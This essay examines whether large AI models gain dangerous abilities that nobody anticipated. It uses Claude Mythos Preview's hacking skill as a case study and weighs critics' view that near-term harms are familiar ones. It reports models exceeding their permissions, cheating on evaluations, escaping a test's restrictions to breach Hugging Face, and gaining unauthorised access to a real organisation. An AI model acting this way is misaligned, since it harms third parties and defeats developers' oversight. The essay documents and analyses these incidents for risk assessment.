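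The last two rows come from the same attempts. The average number of steps rose by just over a third, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten attempts. An all-or-nothing score makes steady progress look sudden, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic.

Signs of partial skill also appeared in the Firefox test before any model did well on it. Anthropic read a few records of the attempts and suspects that another earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the same two promising flaws but could not exploit them.

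It is less clear how dangerous the model would be outside a test. AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April the model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Some critics expect slower effects partly because of such differences between tests and real networks.

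### In what sense was the ability unanticipated?

The easiest of the four senses of "unanticipated" to check is whether Anthropic aimed for the ability. Carlini and colleagues write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these hacking skills, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. But Anthropic did train the model to program, and the two skills are closely related, because a programmer who can find a flaw in order to repair it has already done part of an attacker's work.

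People could also see in advance that AI models were getting better at hacking. AISI has tracked this ability since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. No model completed an expert-level task until April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of such tasks. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

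AISI also measures the pace of this progress. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Someone who followed these figures could have predicted that the next models would be better hackers, but would have underestimated by how much.

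Descriptions of a model's abilities can go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A company that relied on that statement to decide how urgently to install security updates would have been misled within weeks. The statement is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview surprised Anthropic, because it described the older model and made no prediction about the next one. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and signs during training had already suggested that its general abilities would be very strong.

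Anthropic's best models also improved faster overall in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. Their scores on Anthropic's combined measure of hundreds of tests rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the two periods. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had not aimed for the ability, and published trends had not predicted how large it would be. But Anthropic detected it before general release and recognised what criminals could do with it, so the case supports the third premise only in a limited form.

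### Why the chain broke in April

Two of the four conditions held when Anthropic announced the model. It could break into at least some systems, and many targets were exposed. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the model rated as serious, and the makers of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Outside experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, so its ratings were probably not much too high.

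The other two conditions were not met because of people's decisions. Anthropic found the ability within six weeks of giving the model to its staff. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it then gave access only to selected organisations, such as companies and open-source developers that maintain important software. This let defenders start finding and repairing flaws before criminals had the same tool.

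Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company prevented harm by testing for the hacking ability and then choosing caution over sales. A developer that tested less, or needed the income more, could have released the same model and discovered the ability only after attacks had harmed people.

Carlini and colleagues expect that models like this will eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defence. The comparison is reasonable for software that someone still maintains, but less reassuring for old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates, since an attacker can exploit a newly discovered flaw indefinitely.

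### How long the head start lasted

Similar models appeared quickly. On April 30, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the two models' scores on AISI's separate hacking tasks differed by no more than the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result in April. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, adds that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, though it needed more guidance from its user.

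Three weeks is a short time to repair software. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details. However, GPT-5.5's ordinary users may not have had access to all the abilities AISI measured, because developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equivalent that anyone could download would have appeared between August and November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and in July AISI found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models. But once such a model is public, its developer cannot take it back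 or restrict who uses it.

Anthropic widened access in stages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that the April announcement alarmed executives and government officials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes the two versions of a successor that the company released two months later. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Testers found no general way to defeat these filters in more than 1,000 hours. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, went only to approved users. By then, Project Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200.

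Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government also imposed export controls on both versions in June, citing national security, and that the controls forced Anthropic to suspend access. The government had lifted the controls by June 30. Verified security teams in the American public sector have been able to use the newer Mythos 5.2 since November 30, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

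Restricting a model in this way keeps it from attackers, but also from most of the people who have to defend against them. When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that an ability makes little difference to the industry if only 200 organisations have it.

### Documented harm

In May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview, Google's security researchers found the first publicly known case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. According to Kumari's *Google reports its first discovery of a zero-day exploit made with AI*, they warned the company whose software was at risk, and it repaired the flaw. The criminals had apparently planned to use the attack on a large scale. ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* reports that Google had "high confidence" that an AI model was involved, partly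 because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score.

The ability, the harmful intention and the exposed target were all present, and Google may have stopped the attack just in time. But Google did not name the AI model, so it is unclear from this case whether powerful new models were necessary. The flaw was also of limited use because an attacker needed a valid username and password to exploit it.

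Later reports suggest that criminals have moved beyond preparation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Google had seen an AI system turn flaws into real attacks without human help. A rise in known flaws would be weaker evidence, because the yearly total had already grown about sevenfold in ten years, mostly before AI played much of a part.

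Harm has also occurred without any criminal involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained access to passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

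All four conditions held in this case, which makes it the best evidence for the fifth premise. Keeping the model from the public did not help, because the harm came from inside the developer's laboratory. But the case does not fit the whole argument, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and so knew that they might have it. OpenAI failed to prevent, and apparently did not expect, the models' use of that ability against another company.

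### The limits of testing before release

Developers can restrict a dangerous model only if their tests reveal the danger, and Mythos Preview was too good for many of Anthropic's tests. On one set of 35 hacking challenges, it solved every challenge in all ten attempts. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. AISI had a similar problem, because Mythos Preview solved its six longest tasks every time, even though each would take an expert more than eight hours.

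Anthropic therefore asked the model to look for unknown flaws in real software, which it could not have memorised. In some tests with older flaws, Mythos Preview had referred to published instructions for exploiting them. But tests on real software produce no standard score, and experts have to check the results by hand, so they had reviewed only 198 of the thousands of reports. Anthropic admits that its assessments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective judgement.

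Harder tests became available within about six weeks of the announcement. One covered 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component. Mythos Preview gained complete control of the component in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions. A test like this can distinguish Mythos Preview from its successors, but it came too late to inform the decision about releasing the model.

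A model can also do better after testing ends. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had done so in three. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

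A model's measured ability also depends on how much computation it is allowed. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter tasks to keep results comparable over time. In the network simulations it allowed 100 million, and it expected success to keep rising beyond that. An attacker with more money than the tester may therefore get more out of the same model. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, since AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

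Some behaviour appears only when people use a model for real work. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded their permissions to finish tasks for Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had not realised how risky these versions were when it gave them to its staff. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the problem occurred. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and believes that later training greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

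Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in a later review of 141,006 hacking tests, Anthropic found three, or about one in 47,000, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. At that rate, a developer who ran 1,000 tests would have only a 2% chance of seeing the event, and would need about 141,000 tests for a 95% chance. Yet a model that carried out a million similar tasks would do it about 21 times. The rate would differ elsewhere, because these cases happened only after someone had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. Even so, a clean result from a few thousand tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave when people use it many millions of times.

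### What the case shows about size

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's parameter count, so outsiders can't compare it with the number of neurons or synapses in a brain. The model may well be very large, and its size may have contributed to the general improvements that Anthropic credits for its hacking skill. Those improvements could also have come from better training data or more reinforcement learning.

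Comparisons with other models give little reason to think size was decisive. Kimi K3 trails the leading American models at hacking, although it has far more parameters than the brain has neurons. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model. The smaller model that Schneier mentions suggests skilled guidance can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

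Mythos Preview's general improvement did not increase its danger equally in every field. In Anthropic's trials of whether it could help people plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan produced with its help had critical flaws, and the company left its assessment of that risk roughly unchanged. Anthropic could not have learned from a parameter count that hacking was the ability to worry about. The case supports the third and fourth premises, because the model gained a dangerous ability that Anthropic had not aimed for and that was greater than published trends implied. It does not support the first premise, because nothing about the case depended on matching the brain.

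## The case that near-term risks are narrower

Breaking into computers, stealing data and cheating people out of money are much older than language models. A critic of the argument about unforeseeable danger can therefore accept everything that happened with Claude Mythos Preview and still hold that the risks of large models are fairly narrow and well understood. The critics' case combines three claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

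- Large models will mostly cause harms of known kinds, such as errors, bias, fraud, loss of privacy and deliberate misuse.
- The pace of that harm depends more on how quickly people and institutions adopt AI than on what the models can do.
- Talk of unforeseeable powers draws attention away from harms that people can already measure.

### The risks OpenAI listed in 2020

In OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave an early list of such harms. They expected people to use the model's fluent writing to produce misinformation, spam, fraudulent essays and phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords. Many of these activities had needed a person to write convincing text, so a model that could do the writing would make them easier.

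OpenAI's researchers looked for misuse of GPT-2 on forums about computer fraud and malware. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no successful attempts. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as hackers working for governments. Reliability was one obstacle, because a bot that makes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%. The researchers expected later models to be reliable enough to interest more criminals.

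GPT-3's developers also measured its gender bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" and comparing the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, so male words were typically about three times as likely, if the logarithms are natural. With "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, or about eight and a half times as likely. With "incompetent" instead, it was almost the same as the original figure.

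Later evidence supports much of the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail, and its use by criminal and state-linked groups in cyberattacks. The report grew out of a summit of governments and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

But the misuse examples in the GPT-3 paper did not include finding flaws in software or helping someone plan a biological attack. Brown and colleagues warned that misuse is hard to anticipate, because people often use a model for something its makers never intended.

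### What "stochastic parrots" got right and wrong

The best-known account of the familiar harms is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of text according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

Models were predicted to reproduce the prejudices of the people who write most of the internet. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. OpenAI then selected much of GPT-3's training text for its similarity to GPT-2's. Removing the bias is difficult even for developers who want to remove it. Participants in the workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*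 pointed out that bias usually depends on how people use a model, and GPT-3 has too many uses for developers to correct for all of them in its training text.

Bender and colleagues also warned that attackers could extract personal information from a model's training data, and cited an experiment in which larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. They worried most about systems that convincingly imitate people, because readers tend to assume that fluent text has an accountable author. That concern looks well founded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. The related prediction that extremists would use machine-written text to recruit people has less support so far. The report found real cases of manipulation with AI, but not widespread use.

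"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has held up less well in its assumptions about ability. It claimed that a language model has no "model of the world" because its training data contain only the form of language. Yet Kenneth Li's team later found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, and language models now answer open problems in mathematics. Philosophers can still dispute whether this counts as understanding, but assuming that models lack understanding has been a poor way to predict what they can do.

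Bender and colleagues mistakenly assumed that a model's answers would not be credible if users asked it for "dangerous knowledge" (their example was tax avoidance). In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Bender and colleagues also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language and social attitudes. Developers have partly avoided the problem by training existing models a little further, which Bender and colleagues had suggested as a possible remedy, and by connecting models to current sources of information.

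Some commentators still rely on the idea that a model only guesses words. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program", and criticizes many left-wing publications for treating this as settling what AI will be able to do. The case for expecting familiar harms doesn't depend on that idea, since a model that can reason is, if anything, more useful to a fraudster than one that can only imitate.

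Bender and colleagues also made a point that supports the other side. Someone testing a model for bias must first decide which social groups to check, and can overlook one. Testers can overlook abilities in the same way, so even a known kind of harm can surprise them.

### A familiar harm can grow

People can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how much of it there will be. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personal emails a day and one in 1,000 succeeds, which makes one victim every 50 days. With a model that writes 20,000 equally good emails a day, the fraudster finds 20 victims every day. A bank that planned for the old rate can't cope with the new one. Hacking is a real example. Everyone knew about it long before Mythos Preview, but the model was better at it than published trends implied.

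The categories are also very broad. A deliberately engineered pandemic would count as misuse, so the claim that future harms will be of known kinds is compatible with almost any catastrophe. Even so, some events fit the categories badly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, but nobody had asked them to attack that company, so "misuse by people" doesn't describe the incident well.

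When a risk is familiar, organisations can strengthen existing defences instead of inventing new ones, though this helps only if they can do it quickly enough. Banks already know how to flag suspicious payments, and software companies know how to repair flaws.

### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for people to respond. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

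The argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of an innovation, meaning a product built on the invention. Diffusion, which can take decades, begins when people adopt the product and continues as they change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors.

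One of the essay's examples is a program from the American company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. This was an ordinary error with serious consequences, and it gives hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

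Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs.

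Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to survive but also to reform, a position they place between two others. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome institutional obstacles. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them.

The argument about adoption applies better to AI's benefits than to its misuse. A hospital has to test a program, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using it, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, and the victim needn't have adopted AI. Slow institutions can make the harm worse by delaying repairs. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came before OpenAI had released the model it was testing.

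Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many defences besides making the models themselves safe. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not make AI comparable to earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair objection to the label "normal technology", but it doesn't show that the later effects will be sudden. The reply also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

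The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. However, probably fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it is much easier for a person to start using a chatbot than for an institution such as a hospital to reorganise its work around AI.

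### Harms that researchers have measured

Many researchers would rather study the errors that chatbots already make than imagine future disasters. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (AI Democracy Projects and Proof News, 2024) contrasts "spectacular hypothetical harms" with the slow erosion of truth by hundreds of small mistakes. In its tests, about half of the chatbots' answers were judged inaccurate by a majority of the expert raters. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, wrote that Californians could vote by text message.

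More recent tests still find many errors. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI services. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

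Error rates varied more by service than by question. On voting, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used a programming interface instead of the website. The researchers had separately compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

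These figures count only wrong answers. To estimate how many votes were lost because of them, researchers would also need to know how many people asked such questions and believed the answers without checking them.

To test political advice in Hungary, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters, each with the views of a party on the 2026 national ballot, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini how each voter should vote. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that 96% of the responses included at least one party that was not on the ballot. ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed profile of a Tisza supporter. Tisza had grown rapidly only after 2024, so the training data may have contained too little about it. The researchers found no sign of deliberate bias and did not claim that the answers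 changed the election result.

Chatbots also misattribute journalism. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes an experiment from early 2025 in which researchers gave eight AI search tools material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its source. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity, the most accurate tool, was wrong 37% of the time.

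Measuring a harm helps people reduce it. States United's *AI and Elections* examines 497 answers collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in September and October 2025. CyberScoop reports factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's, but none in a smaller follow-up in three states in 2026. Google had begun to replace written summaries with lists of links, which may explain part of its improvement because such lists contain few statements that could be wrong. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the company added voting information to ChatGPT that a specialist organisation compiles with election officials.

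This is good evidence for studying present harms, but many are harder to measure than chatbot errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even for well-documented harms such as AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images, there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* cites it as an example of a wider wish to push talk of threats to humanity's survival aside or into the distant future. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents people suing AI companies over copyright, makes a similar complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), arguing that science-fiction scenarios give people an outlet for their fears but don't point to realistic changes in policy. He does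 accept that an AI system could hack its way out of the environment meant to contain it, and says this is already happening.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect ordinary people's views of its risks. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms were.

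The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

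*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested political messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, which suggests that catastrophe doesn't hold the public's attention especially well.

This is fairly strong evidence against distraction among the public, but critics also worry about officials, funders and researchers, whose time and money are limited. Survey responses to a few headlines can't show how a ministry divides its budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped several topics from its 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. It leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. This division of labour may work well, but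 it shows that institutions sometimes have to choose which risks to work on, even if people can worry about both kinds.

### Harms that leave no record

A preference for measurable harms also has a blind spot. A rare disaster may leave nothing to measure until it happens. Suppose that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Four years without one would still be more likely than not, with a probability of

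0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

If the yearly chance were 1%, the probability would be 96%. The quiet years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are therefore weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, and even weaker evidence about future models, which may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

The absence of a record doesn't show that the risk is high, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Its experts judge the evidence to be robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future abilities, they must rely on laboratory studies, models and theory.

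They don't recommend particular policies, but they describe the advantages of using several safeguards at once, since any one may fail. Their evidence ends in December 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach. Within months, both events gave governments far more direct evidence about hacking.

### Where the two sides now stand

The two sides have moved closer on several points. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats fraud and unreliable answers as serious problems alongside loss of human control. Narayanan's slides and the report both say that a model's test scores poorly predict its performance in real use. Both sides also want hospitals, software makers and other institutions to prepare better for failures.

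People can accept that AI is a normal technology and still support regulating it. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping chess programs with protein models and chatbots is partly marketing. This is a useful warning against sweeping predictions about "AI", but a weaker objection to the argument about unforeseen abilities, which concerns individual models that people can test.

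A more consequential dispute is how far success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on the two. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If the gap persists, models may keep surprising people in mathematics and hacking while remaining poor at running a long project without help. If it closes, AI systems could do more of the work that now depends on human organisations, and the slow pace of those organisations will offer less protection.

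The sides also differ over whether to slow the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself because it impedes progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. People who fear unforeseen abilities have a different reason to want a delay. Institutions can't prepare for a danger until someone identifies it, and a delay would give testers more time to do that.
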